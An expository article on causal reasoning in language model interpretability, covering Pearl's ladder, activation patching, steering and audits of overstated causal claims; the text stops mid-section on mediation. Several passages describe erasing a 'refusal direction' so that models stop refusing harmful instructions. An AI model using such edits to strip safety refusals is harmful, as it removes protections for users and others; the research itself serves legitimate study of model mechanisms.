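# Interventional and counterfactual claims in language model interpretability

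## Three kinds of causal question, and where chance enters a language model

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network. In much of the work on language models, researchers change something inside the model and observe the effect on the text it produces. Some of these experiments show what a change does in general, over many prompts or repetitions. Others show what would have happened on one particular occasion if only that thing had been different. The two are easy to confuse, partly because papers often report them in the same words, but they support different conclusions about reliance, meaning the model's actual use of a component or concept in producing its output.

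Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the lyrics of a copyrighted song, and the chatbot declines. A researcher with a record of the network's internal numbers from that exchange can ask whether, across many conversations, the numbers tend to look like this when the chatbot declines. This is a question about association. She can also ask what happens to the refusal rate when she overwrites the numbers, which is a question about intervention. Finally, she can ask a counterfactual question, which is whether this user would have got the lyrics if the numbers had been different and nothing else had. A good answer to one of these questions may not answer the next.

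### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns every token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector at every token position out of the vectors below. The vector at one layer and one position is an activation. From the topmost activation at the last position the model computes a score z for each token in its vocabulary, and it turns the scores into probabilities:

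p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which controls how evenly the probability spreads over the tokens. A sampler then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. At temperature 0 the sampler takes the highest-scoring token every time, which researchers call greedy decoding. A run is one pass of the model over a prompt, together with its output.

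In principle, a language model's calculation of the probabilities for the next token is deterministic, and chance enters by design only when a token is drawn from them. A reply takes many draws, and an early one can matter a great deal because all the later text builds on it. For example, a reply that opens with an apology seldom goes on to give the lyrics.

Researchers can intervene in this process in several ways. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with one from another run, such as a run on a harmless request. Steering adds a chosen vector to activations to push the output towards some behaviour. Concept flipping changes the part of an activation that encodes a concept so that it encodes a different value, such as "harmless" instead of "harmful". Concept erasure removes the information that encodes the concept.

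*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) gives formulas for steering and erasure in the case of refusal. Both use the "refusal direction" r, which is the mean of the activations h over prompts that the model refused minus their mean over prompts that it did not refuse. The vector r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Steering replaces h with h + α r̂, where α sets the strength. Erasure replaces h with h − (r̂ᵀh) r̂, which removes only the component of h along r̂.

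### The ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged the three kinds of question as rungs of a ladder. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) matches them with seeing, doing and imagining, and illustrates the upper two with a headache. "If I take aspirin, will my headache go?" is a question about an intervention. "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is a counterfactual question, since it is about a headache that has already gone.

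To make the rungs exact one needs a structural causal model, a set of equations giving each variable as a function of its causes and of outside factors. In the definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) give in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, such a model has four parts:

- the exogenous variables U, which are the outside factors that the model takes as given;
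- the endogenous variables V, whose values the model explains;
- a function for each endogenous variable, v_i = f_i(pa_i, u_i), where pa_i stands for the values of its direct causes and u_i for the outside factors that bear on it;
- a probability distribution P(U) over the outside factors.

All the randomness comes from the exogenous variables U, which represent outside factors. Once these have values u, the equations determine every other variable. In a causal model of a chatbot, the sampler's random draws would be exogenous, and the activations and the reply would be endogenous.

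The association rung concerns P(y | x), the probability that Y = y among the cases in which X happened to be x. Intervention needs a new symbol, the operator do(x), which replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation and the distribution of the outside factors unchanged. Let Y_x(u) be the value that Y takes in the altered equations when the outside factors are u. Then P(y | do(x)) is the total probability of all the u for which Y_x(u) = y.

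A counterfactual probability, P(Y_x′ = y′ | x, y), is the probability that Y would have been y′ had X been x′, given that X was in fact x and Y was y. The formula describes two worlds, the actual one to the right of the bar and an altered one to the left, and both have the same exogenous noise u. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, define counterfactuals this way, as the joint behaviour of several altered settings that share their exogenous noise.

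Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, take refusal up the ladder and state at each rung what a finding would support. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.)

| Rung | Question about refusal | What a yes supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does the activation predict refusal? | One can read refusal off this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
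| Intervention | Does overwriting the activation change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is *the* mechanism of refusal, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak worked, would a certain change to the activation have brought a refusal? | On this run, the change would have done so | Whether it would do so on other prompts |

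Association and intervention can give opposite rankings of two treatments. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, describe a clinic where a patient's age, U, on a scale from 0 to 1, affects both which treatment they get and whether they recover. Physicians give treatment 0 to patients with U of 0.8 or more and treatment 1 to everybody else. Patients recover on treatment 0 if their U is below 0.4, and on treatment 1 if it is below 0.4 − η, where η is between 0 and 0.4. If η = 0.1, the clinic's records show that nobody on treatment 0 recovered and that 37.5% of those on treatment 1 did. Yet giving everyone treatment 0 would cure 40% of them, and giving everyone treatment 1 only 30%. Treatment 0 looks useless in the records because physicians gave it only to patients whom neither treatment could help.

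Similarly, Joshi and colleagues point out that an activation may predict refusal accurately only because earlier layers encode some other concept that influences both the activation and the refusal. Overwriting the activation tests this. Arditi and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They erased the refusal direction at all layers and token positions while the models responded to 100 harmful instructions, and refusal rates fell. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions.

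This is a solid interventional result, but only for refusals of that kind. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), erasing a direction derived from safety refusals made those refusals collapse, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the time in several categories unrelated to safety, such as requests too incomplete to answer. A direction built from all 11 categories pooled together suppressed refusal much more broadly, so the different kinds of refusal seem to share a large component. We can't tell from any of these rates what would have happened to the user who wanted the lyrics.

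### Abduction, action, prediction

Pearl's method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps, which Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023) set out in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*:

1. Abduction: infer the outside factors from what one observed, which means working out P(u | x, y).
2. Action: replace the equation for X with X = x′.
3. Prediction: compute Y from the altered equations, using the outside factors inferred in the abduction step.

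An interventional calculation differs from a counterfactual one only by skipping abduction. It uses the same action and prediction steps with the original P(u), without updating it on what happened.

It can be a large difference. In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A patient who takes a certain drug survives only if resistant. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients survive and 30% of the others. So treating everyone would save 25%, and treating no one would save 40%. (The raw records suggest the reverse, with 74% survival among the treated and 32% among the untreated, because physicians give the drug mostly to patients with a symptom that only resistant people show.)

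Would the drug have saved the untreated patients who died? The first step, abduction, is to infer how many of them were resistant. Untreated patients who died make up 48.3% of the population, and those who were also resistant make up 1.05%, so about 2.2% of these patients were resistant (0.0105 / 0.483). The action is to give them all the drug. The prediction is that only the resistant ones live, so the drug would have saved about 2.2% of them. The interventional figure of 25% is right for a patient we know nothing about, but badly wrong for these patients, because their deaths are evidence about their resistance. By the same procedure, 10.8% of the untreated patients who survived would also have survived on the drug, and nearly nine in ten would have died. The physicians had chosen rather well whom to treat, although giving everybody the drug would have been a disaster.

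All of this depended on having the equations. A trial on people could not have supplied the answer, since, as Pearl notes, nobody can take a drug back from patients who have had it and watch how they would have fared without it. (A neural network, unlike a patient, one can run again.)

### Two models that no experiment on rates can tell apart

Perhaps a sufficiently careful experiment would do instead of the equations. A small example shows why it would not. Let X be a switch that turns a steering vector on (1) or off (0), and let Y be 1 if the chatbot refuses and 0 if it answers. Let U be a fair coin that lands before the reply begins, independently of the switch. Compare two causal models:

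- Model A: Y = U
- Model B: Y = X xor U

The operation "xor" gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The full models are shown below, and each row has probability one half.

| Coin U | Model A, switch off | Model A, switch on | Model B, switch off | Model B, switch on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | answers | answers | answers | refuses |
| 1 | refuses | refuses | refuses | answers |

Every column contains one refusal, so in both models the chatbot refuses 50% of the time whether the switch is off or on. A researcher could not tell A from B this way, however many runs they collected at each setting, even though the switch never changes an answer in A and changes every answer in B. The individual effect, which is the difference an intervention makes on one run, is 0 on every run of A and either +1 or −1 on every run of B. The average effect, which is the mean of those differences, is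 0 in both models because the switch creates as many refusals in B as it removes.

The three steps give different results in the two models if the switch was on and the chatbot answered. Under model A, abduction gives U = 0, and the chatbot would still have answered with the switch off. Under model B, abduction gives U = 1, and the chatbot would have refused. So P(Y_0 = 1 | X = 1, Y = 0) is 0 in model A and 1 in model B. Bareinboim and colleagues give the same example, up to a relabelling of the coin, with a patient who took a treatment and died. In one model the patient would have died anyway, and in the other the treatment caused the death.

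Models A and B are two of many possibilities. If a share q of runs followed model B and the rest followed model A, the refusal rate would still be 50% with the switch on or off, and the switch would change a share q of the answers. The data fit any q from 0 to 1. A sizeable average effect narrows this range but does not reduce it to a single value. If the chatbot refuses 10% of the time with the switch off and 70% with it on, the switch must change the answer on at least 60% of runs and at most 80%. The share is 60% if the switch only creates refusals, and 80% if it creates them on 70% of runs and removes them on another 10%.

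### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the coin example is typical. By their causal hierarchy theorem, for almost any structural causal model, complete knowledge of one rung does not determine the rung above, because some other model matches the true one on everything on the lower rung but differs from it higher up. The proof for the top two rungs uses an idea similar to the coin example. If a variable responds differently under two settings of the outside factors, swapping those responses with a small probability changes some of the facts about individual cases but keeps the rates under every intervention the same.

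"Almost any" means that the exceptional models form a set of measure zero, so picking a model at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of yielding one. Exceptions do exist, and Bareinboim and colleagues give one: X = U and Y = X, with U a fair coin. Here do(x) makes Y equal to x with certainty. Any other model with the same interventional probabilities must therefore also have Y copy X whatever the outside factors are, so the models agree on every counterfactual. Such exceptions occur only between intervention and counterfactual. Observational data never fix all the interventional facts for any model. The exception is relevant to language models because a language model without sampling noise is close to a deterministic function of its prompt.

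Counterfactual claims may still be possible under the theorem, but they need assumptions that experimental rates cannot supply. One option is to restrict the form of the equations. Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, study families of causal models narrow enough that all the members consistent with a researcher's information give the same answer to every counterfactual question. One of these families has monotonic mechanisms, in which each variable moves in one constant direction as its own outside factor increases. A rule like this would solve the problem with the coin because it excludes model B, where refusal goes up with U when the switch is off and down with U when it is on.

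Ibeling and Icard proved that any assumption that would generally let us infer counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones is impossible to verify statistically. A researcher therefore has to defend the rule on other grounds, such as knowledge of how the system works. With language models she is often in a better position than a physician, because she has the code and can inspect the source of randomness.

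### Five places where chance can enter

In a study of a real language model, several different things play that part.

1. The researcher draws the prompts. The 100 harmful instructions in the refusal experiment stand in for an enormous population of harmful requests, and another hundred would have given somewhat different rates.
2. The sampler draws the tokens. This is sampling noise, and it is present whenever the temperature is above 0.
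3. The computation varies numerically. Graphics processors may add up the same long sum in a different order on different occasions, and because the machine rounds as it goes, the order can affect the last digits. Where two tokens nearly tie, that is enough to change the winner, and the two replies diverge from there.
4. Training involves chance as well. The network's weights start from random values and the training texts arrive in a random order, so a second training run by the same recipe would have produced a different network.
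5. Somebody wrote the text, in circumstances that could have been otherwise. The writer had a purpose, a mood and certain habits of expression, and these shaped the topic, the tone and the wording of the prompt together.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how sampling noise and numerical variation affect refusals. The study collected 20 replies to each of 876 harmful prompts from each of four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model judged each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28% of prompts got more than one verdict across the 20 replies. Some of this variation comes from mixing temperatures, but with the temperature fixed at 1.0 and only the seed changing, the verdict still varied for about 13 to 24% of prompts.

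Larsen found variation for 5 to 12% of prompts even at temperature 0, where the sampler makes no random choices, and attributes it to floating-point arithmetic and to the judge. For one model, Qwen 2.5, the judge alone caused the change for at least 9 of the 81 prompts with changing verdicts. The judge is not part of the model under study, but if Y in the causal model is the judge's verdict, then the judge's inconsistency also belongs among the outside factors. The models tested are small by the standards of late 2026, and the percentages may well differ for the largest models.

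The unstable prompts clustered by topic. Larsen counted a prompt as unstable when fewer than 16 of its 20 replies got the same verdict. Of the 112 requests for copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. A single refusal to supply song lyrics is therefore weak evidence of how the model usually responds, even to the same prompt.

The phrase "the same input" is therefore ambiguous. If a team reports that a steering vector changed a model's answer on the same input, they may have kept the prompt but let the sampler draw afresh. Repeated many times, this comparison shows how much the vector shifts the probability of refusal for that prompt. The claim is still interventional, even though it concerns only one prompt, because it describes the outcomes to expect when a researcher sets something to a value and draws the outside factors anew. A single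 pair of runs shows very little. In Larsen's study, one prompt, a request for a copyrighted passage, got ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full answers in 20 runs without any intervention on the network, so sampling alone could explain a refusal followed by a full answer.

Alternatively, the team may have kept both the prompt and the sampler's random draws. If the arithmetic also comes out the same, the two runs differ only in the vector and its consequences. The team can then make a counterfactual claim, which describes what one observed run would have given had something differed, with its outside factors unchanged. Joshi and colleagues include this condition in their definition of a counterfactual output, "while holding all other external factors fixed". The team must still choose how to model the sampler, because that determines what counts as the same draw once the vector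 has altered the probabilities.

Both comparisons take the trained network as given, which is fine for a claim about this chatbot's refusal. But a claim that models trained by this recipe refuse in this way treats the training run as one draw among many, so repeating the experiment a thousand times on a single network adds no evidence for it.

The ambiguity is most awkward when it involves the writer's circumstances. Suppose a researcher wants to know what the chatbot would have done had the user asked politely. She can insert "please" and keep every other word. She can also ask what the same person, with the same purpose and habits of expression, would have typed in a more polite mood. That message might have been longer, vaguer about the song, or full of apologies. Either text could arguably count as the same input with only the politeness changed, and the chatbot may refuse one and answer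 the other.

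## What interpretability papers mean by "counterfactual"

A researcher might call either of those polite messages a counterfactual input without claiming anything about what the chatbot would have told the user who wanted the lyrics. In interpretability papers, "counterfactual" often just describes something the researchers altered. The word has at least seven senses in this literature. The table applies them to "Paris is the capital of", a prompt from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The last column shows which senses involve a counterfactual claim in the strict sense, which is a claim about one fixed run.

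| What the word applies to | Example | Claim about a fixed run? |
|---|---|---|
| An edited input | The prompt "Rome is the capital of" | No |
| An activation that the model would not naturally have on this input | Zeros in place of the activation at "Paris" | No |
| A copy altered in one respect | The activation at "Paris", changed to encode an Italian city and otherwise the same | No |
| A false fact | "Paris is the capital of Italy" | No |
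| An activation rebuilt from edited features | The activation at "Paris" after a researcher turns up a feature for coffee | No |
| The smallest input change that alters a decision | The smallest edit to the prompt that stops the model from answering "France" | Yes, about one decision |
| An outcome in Pearl's sense | What the model would have written on this run had the activation at "Paris" been different, with the same random draws | Yes |

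### Names for something altered

Li and colleagues train language models to predict the results of patching experiments. In their example, a researcher runs a model on the Paris prompt but replaces an activation with the corresponding one from the Rome prompt. They call the Rome prompt the counterfactual input and the model's pass over it the counterfactual run. The model does process the Rome prompt, and in the ordinary way, so the run is counterfactual only by comparison with the Paris prompt.

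Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, defines a counterfactual as "any activation that a model component would not naturally take given input x". This includes zeros, an average over many texts, and an activation from another prompt. Some researchers reserve the word for inputs whose correct answer differs from the original input's. Mueller finds this too narrow, since overwriting a neuron's activation by hand can also change the behaviour the neuron is responsible for.

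*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) uses "counterfactual" as in "counterfactual examples", for an altered version of something that is "similar to the original element in all aspects except one" (the definition is in a footnote). Overwriting an activation with zeros does not fit this definition, because it changes far more than one aspect of the activation. The paper's method, AlterRep, comes closer by changing how an activation encodes a grammatical feature, although the researchers describe it in another footnote as only an approximation of the counterfactual.

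*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) calls its edited activations latent counterfactuals and the resulting texts counterfactual outputs. To edit an activation, the method translates it into a list of interpretable features, raises one feature, and translates the list back. The translation is imperfect, so the new activation differs from the old one by the translation error as well as the edit, and it may be unlike anything the model normally produces. The evaluation used 210 open-ended prompts and ten topics, such as coffee and chess, and measured how often raising a topic's feature brought the topic into the text. Such a success rate supports an interventional claim.

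The false facts come from research on knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the CounterFact dataset for this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). According to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), CounterFact has 21,919 records, each with a prompt, the correct answer and a "counterfactual edit request", the answer the edited model should give instead. Other prompts in each record test whether the edit carries over to a paraphrase and whether it leaves neighbouring facts unchanged. "Counterfactual" has its everyday meaning here, contrary to fact. A successful edit shows how the edited model answers, without comparing that answer to an earlier run. Li and colleagues later used CounterFact to make "counterfactual pairs" of prompts, so one sentence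 of their paper uses the word in both senses.

A quick test for all these cases is to replace "counterfactual" with "altered" or "false". If the sentence keeps its meaning, the word only describes a stimulus. Whether the finding is an average or an individual effect then depends on what the researchers did with that stimulus.

### Claims about one case

The test fails for counterfactual explanations, which began as a way to explain the decisions of automated classifiers. The "counterfactual examples" that Ravfogel and colleagues mention belong to the same field. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if her income had been £2,000 higher, and that no smaller change would have been enough. This claim is about one decision, and if the classifier is deterministic, the bank can check it by changing the income on the form and running the classifier again.

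The claim covers only how the classifier responds to a changed form. In life, someone with a higher income might also have had a different job and different savings, and a politer user might have written a different message altogether. For a chatbot that samples its replies, the explanation "without this word, the model would have complied" also requires holding the random draws fixed, given the instability that Larsen found.

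Interpretability researchers also took the word from philosophy. Mueller traces it to David Lewis's theory of causation, on which an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. Lewis was writing about particular events. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, report that "causal method" in interpretability generally means a method that uses counterfactual interventions on a model or its inputs. They measure the importance of a component z by its indirect effect:

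IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here m is some measure of the output on input x, z₁ is the component's natural value, and z₂ is the value the researcher sets. The formula uses the do-operator, which belongs to the intervention rung, although the name "counterfactual intervention" comes from a theory about single events. For one prompt without sampling, the interventional and counterfactual quantities may be equal.

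Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, criticize the literature for using Pearl's terms "casually and at times imprecisely", especially "counterfactual". They adopt Pearl's sense and follow his three steps, treating the sampling noise as the outside factor, to get the counterfactual version of a sentence that a model has produced. Ravfogel was also first author of the AlterRep paper, which used "counterfactual" to mean an altered copy. Both papers define the term, so readers can tell which sense applies.

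Joshi and colleagues use "counterfactual" in different senses in two abstracts for the same position paper. In one, they describe a counterfactual claim as one about what the model would have output for the same prompt under an intervention that nobody performed. In the other, on the paper's poster page, they define counterfactuals as "predictions of behaviour on unseen examples". This eighth sense concerns whether a finding generalises, and it does not require an observed run.

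### An audit of 186 claims

The same position paper, which came out in February 2026 and was accepted at the machine learning conference ICML, includes a pilot study of how often wording goes beyond evidence. Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers published between 2021 and 2026. Each claim received two scores. The method rung is the highest rung that the experiment could support, and the claim rung is the one that the wording suggests. The gap is the claim rung minus the method rung, or zero if the method rung is higher. These are some of the entries in the codebook:

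| Rung | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Probing (training a classifier to read a concept off activations); recording which features are active | "correlates with", "is decodable from" |
| 2. Intervention | Activation patching; ablation (removing a component's contribution); steering; edits to weights | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| 3. Counterfactual | Patching that asks about one given prompt; tests of necessity; proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "the circuit" |

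One claim had no valid score. Of the other 185, 53.5% had a gap, with a 95% interval of about 44 to 63%. The gap was one rung for 41.1% of claims, typically because a paper described a patching result with words such as "performs" or "the circuit". It was two rungs for 12.4%, as when a paper described a successful probe with the words "the model encodes". Gaps were about as common in abstracts (53.3%) as in the rest of the papers (52.9%), so lack of space does not explain the strong wording.

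The rate was highest in papers on circuit discovery, which look for a subset of a network's components that performs some task.

| Type of paper | Papers | Average share of claims with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit discovery | 16 | 64% |
| Knowledge localisation | 3 | 50% |
| Other | 19 | 47% |
| Evaluation or benchmark | 5 | 45% |
| Applied or production | 7 | 35% |

Several of these groups are too small to compare closely. The low rate for applied papers is plausible, though, because they tend to report how well a system works and have less reason to describe what happens inside the model.

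### How far to trust the figure

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, did the main annotation by reading the papers, picking out the claims and assigning the rungs. Humans defined the rungs and reviewed the worked examples that guided the model. In a check of 43 claims against the original papers, 84% needed no correction, and most errors concerned only where in the paper a claim appeared.

Seven language models, again including Opus 4.5, then scored all the claims separately. Joshi and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.66 for the method rung but 0.56 for the claim rung, below the threshold of 0.6 that they had set in advance. All seven models chose the same claim rung for only 34.4% of claims. Even their agreement may reflect shared biases, since they learned from much of the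 same literature.

This disagreement changes the result a lot. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% when DeepSeek V3 did the scoring to 65.6% with Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 found a gap in 41.9% of claims when it worked from one fixed prompt, compared with 53.5% in the longer interactive sessions that produced the main result. The 41.9% figure falls outside the 95% interval, which accounts for the choice of papers but not for variation in the annotations.

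The rate also depends on how one treats conventional phrases. A team that writes "the circuit" may mean only the circuit it found. Joshi and colleagues identified 12 claims whose gap rested solely on such phrases, and the rate fell to 47.0% when they counted these as having no gap. They conclude that between 47 and 54% of claims are worded at a higher rung than their evidence supports, depending on the coding. The spread between annotators suggests a wider range. The coding also ignored hedging, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes".

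The examples in the codebook's third row, for counterfactual claims, are the main problem for the fixed-run reading, because they are not about what one observed run would have given. "This layer encodes sentiment" is a claim about what a layer represents across many texts. "This is the circuit for refusal", taken literally, is a claim that no other circuit does the job. Joshi and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that the step from finding a circuit to finding the only one is a failure to rule out alternatives, not a mismatch of rungs. Their checklist for authors at the end of the paper also places "X encodes Y" under association, two rungs below its position in the codebook. A probing paper that concludes "the model encodes sentiment" would therefore pass the checklist but have the largest possible gap in the audit.

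The coding can also miss an overstatement. Suppose a team shows that a chatbot would have answered one particular request if a certain activation had been different, and claims to have found the refusal circuit. The method and the claim are both on the third rung, so the gap is zero. But one run cannot show that this is the only circuit that would produce the refusal, or that it matters for other requests.

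The 53.5% is therefore a rough estimate of how often interpretability papers use stronger wording than their methods warrant, which happens for several reasons. It does not measure how often researchers mistake an average effect for an individual one. Joshi and colleagues write that the gap rate "should not be cited as evidence that mechanistic interpretability findings are untrustworthy", and they attribute the gap to a lack of shared vocabulary. One of their examples of strong wording is a paper that claims to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm, and several groups have replicated that paper's findings.

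### Unstated assumptions

Three months later, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined the same literature for a different fault, the failure to disclose identification assumptions. These are the conditions under which a causal claim follows from an experiment. Patching, for example, supports a claim about a particular pathway only if the patch does not activate a normally dormant parallel circuit.

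Lin and Liu chose ten papers, many of them well known, and one person coded them. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Eight made their causal claims only implicitly. The coder did not count "causal interventions" as an explicit causal claim if a paper used the phrase only to name its method. Under a looser rule, three of the eight would have counted as explicit. Readers have to make a similar distinction between names and claims when a paper uses the word "counterfactual".

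Eight of the ten papers also relied, fully or partly, on what Lin and Liu call validation metric substitution, which means offering a good score on some measure, such as the size of a patching effect, as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that connect the score to the claim. The main purpose of the other two papers was to criticise such measures.

A larger audit of 30 papers by two human coders gave similar results, but its evidence is weaker than it appears. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. They again found no dedicated section on assumptions, but an abstract would seldom reveal one. They found substitution in 19 papers under a strict rule for settling disagreements and in 26 under a permissive one. Their agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was only 0.26 on Cohen's kappa, another scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.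 Lin and Liu accept that the exact counts depend on the coding rules and do not present them as estimates for the whole field.

As a remedy, Lin and Liu propose a disclosure rule under which authors state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim or a claim of association, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, say what would test each one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They answer the objection that interpretability is engineering rather than causal science by saying that the rule applies only to papers that use causal language. The rule would make many papers clearer, but its first step offers only two categories, association and causation. An average effect over a thousand prompts and a claim about one fixed run would both be classed as causal, and authors could follow the rule without saying what they had held fixed.

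## Patching an activation on one fixed prompt

It is unusually easy to say what activation patching holds fixed: the prompt, the network's weights, and every part of the computation that the patch does not reach. Researchers still disagree about whether the result is only interventional or also counterfactual, meaning that it shows what that particular run would have produced.

### How a patch works

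Joshi and colleagues use the example of a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris". What would it have answered if its activation at layer 5 had been the one it computes for "The Colosseum is in"? A researcher can find out in four steps:

1. She runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and records the logits, which are the scores z that the model gives to the possible next tokens. This is the base run.
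2. She runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and saves the activation she wants to transplant. This is the source run.
3. She runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt again. When the computation reaches layer 5, she puts the saved activation in place of the one the model has just computed, and the layers above continue from there.
4. She compares the logits of this patched run with those of the base run.

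A convenient measure is the change in the gap between two logits:

effect = (z_Rome − z_Paris in the patched run) − (z_Rome − z_Paris in the base run)

If the gap is −6 in the base run and +1 in the patched run, the effect is 7, and the model now gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris".

She also has to decide how much to replace. In the notation of Joshi and colleagues, each layer is a function of the layer directly below it. So if she replaced everything at layer 5, the upper layers would receive exactly what they received in the source run. The model would answer "Rome" because that is its answer to the Colosseum prompt, and she would learn nothing about layer 5. She would learn more by replacing only the activation at one token position, or the output of one attention head (a part of a layer that carries information between positions). The upper layers would then receive a mixture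 of activations from the two runs, and she couldn't tell in advance which answer the model would give.

### The case for calling it interventional

According to Joshi and colleagues, a counterfactual answer requires all three of Pearl's steps. The first, abduction, would be to condition on everything observed in the base run and infer what else, beyond the recorded activations, made the model answer "Paris". The second, action, would be to set layer 5 to its Colosseum value. The third, prediction, would be to compute the new output while keeping what was inferred in the first. They hold that standard patching performs only the action, because it lacks the structural causal model that the other two steps need. They conclude that most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability are interventional claims in counterfactual language.

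A patch may alter how the rest of the network processes a variable, so that the measured effect partly reflects the procedure, such as the choice of source prompt. For example, patching from a prompt about the Kremlin will give different numbers than patching from one about the Colosseum.

### The case for calling it counterfactual

The opposing argument starts from the definitions. Take the prompt x as the exogenous variable, and the activations a and the logits y as the endogenous ones. The equations for a network with L layers are then

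a⁽⁰⁾ = x,  a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾),  y = a⁽ᴸ⁾

These equations come from Joshi and colleagues, and anyone with the weights can compute every function f⁽ˡ⁾ in them. The network is therefore its own structural causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats networks this way and leaves probability out of its theory because the networks it studies are deterministic.

With this model, all three steps are easy. Abduction means inferring the prompt, which the researcher typed herself. The action is the patch, and the computer makes the prediction when it runs the upper layers. Let x₀, a₀ and y₀ be the prompt, activation and output of the base run, and let a′ be the activation from the source run. Then

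P(Y_a′ = y′ | x₀, a₀, y₀) = 1 if the patched run gives y′, and 0 otherwise.

The observed values a₀ and y₀ make no difference here because the prompt already determines them. For the same reason, the interventional probability for this prompt, P(y′ | do(a′), x₀), is also 1 or 0 in the same cases, so the two rungs agree. They differed in the medical example because a patient's death was evidence about a hidden resistance, but the researcher learns nothing about this run from the answer "Paris" that she couldn't already work out.

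Pearl saw that nobody can rerun a drug trial on patients who have already had the drug, an obstacle statisticians call the "fundamental problem of causal inference". It doesn't arise here, because a network with frozen weights retains nothing from one run to the next. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues made this point as early as 2020 in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, where they argue that their method avoids the problem because they can produce the model's output under any intervention.

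This argument succeeds, and Joshi and colleagues seem to accept part of it, since their codebook counts patching on one given prompt as a counterfactual method. They say a counterfactual answer to the Eiffel Tower question would establish that this forward pass would have produced "Rome" with the Colosseum activation, and a successful patched run shows this. They also list as an open question when patching coincides with counterfactual conditioning in transformers.

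The residual stream is a running total that each layer reads and adds to, so patching it at layer 5 changes what all the later layers read. If the question is about the effect of the layer 5 activation, these later changes are part of that effect, and the patched run includes them. They become a problem when a researcher wants to isolate the contribution of one later component or a single concept.

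### When the two coincide

The argument covers only a narrow kind of claim. Besides the same weights, prompt and arithmetic, it needs three conditions:

- The claim is about the activation and not about a concept. The Colosseum activation may also encode that the building is ancient and that it is a stadium, and the patch brings all of this along. So the patched run does not show what the model would have answered if it had merely placed the Eiffel Tower in Italy. That question needs a causal model in which location is a variable, and here the complaint about a missing model is justified.
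- The outcome is the logits, something computed from them such as a probability, or the greedy output. A sampled token also depends on the sampler's draw, which needs separate treatment.
- The researchers report the result for each prompt.

The last condition is the easiest to meet because a patching experiment already produces the individual results. In the coin example, the researcher saw each run with the switch either on or off, so the average effect could be zero even if the switch affected every run. With patching, she sees each run with and without the patch. If a patch raises the refusal rate from 10% to 70% under greedy decoding, she can count the prompts on which the model switched between refusing and not refusing. If a paper reports only the two rates, its readers can work out only that this happened on 60 to 80% of the prompts.

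Joshi and colleagues are right about a large part of the literature for this reason. When they write out what patching establishes, they compare two averages over prompts, and that comparison is interventional. They put necessity on the counterfactual rung, defining it by whether removing a set of components S would have changed the output on a specific input x₀:

y with S set to zero, on x₀ ≠ y on x₀

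They say that this requires a structural model specifying what stays fixed. For a network with greedy decoding, it takes one more run. (If the output stays the same, S may still be involved, because, as Mueller points out, such tests can miss causes that are each sufficient alone.)

### Direct and indirect effects

Pearl's theory of mediation is about how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. Vig and colleagues explain it with one of his examples. A drug gives some patients headaches, they take aspirin, and the aspirin affects the disease. The drug therefore acts on the disease both directly and through the aspirin.

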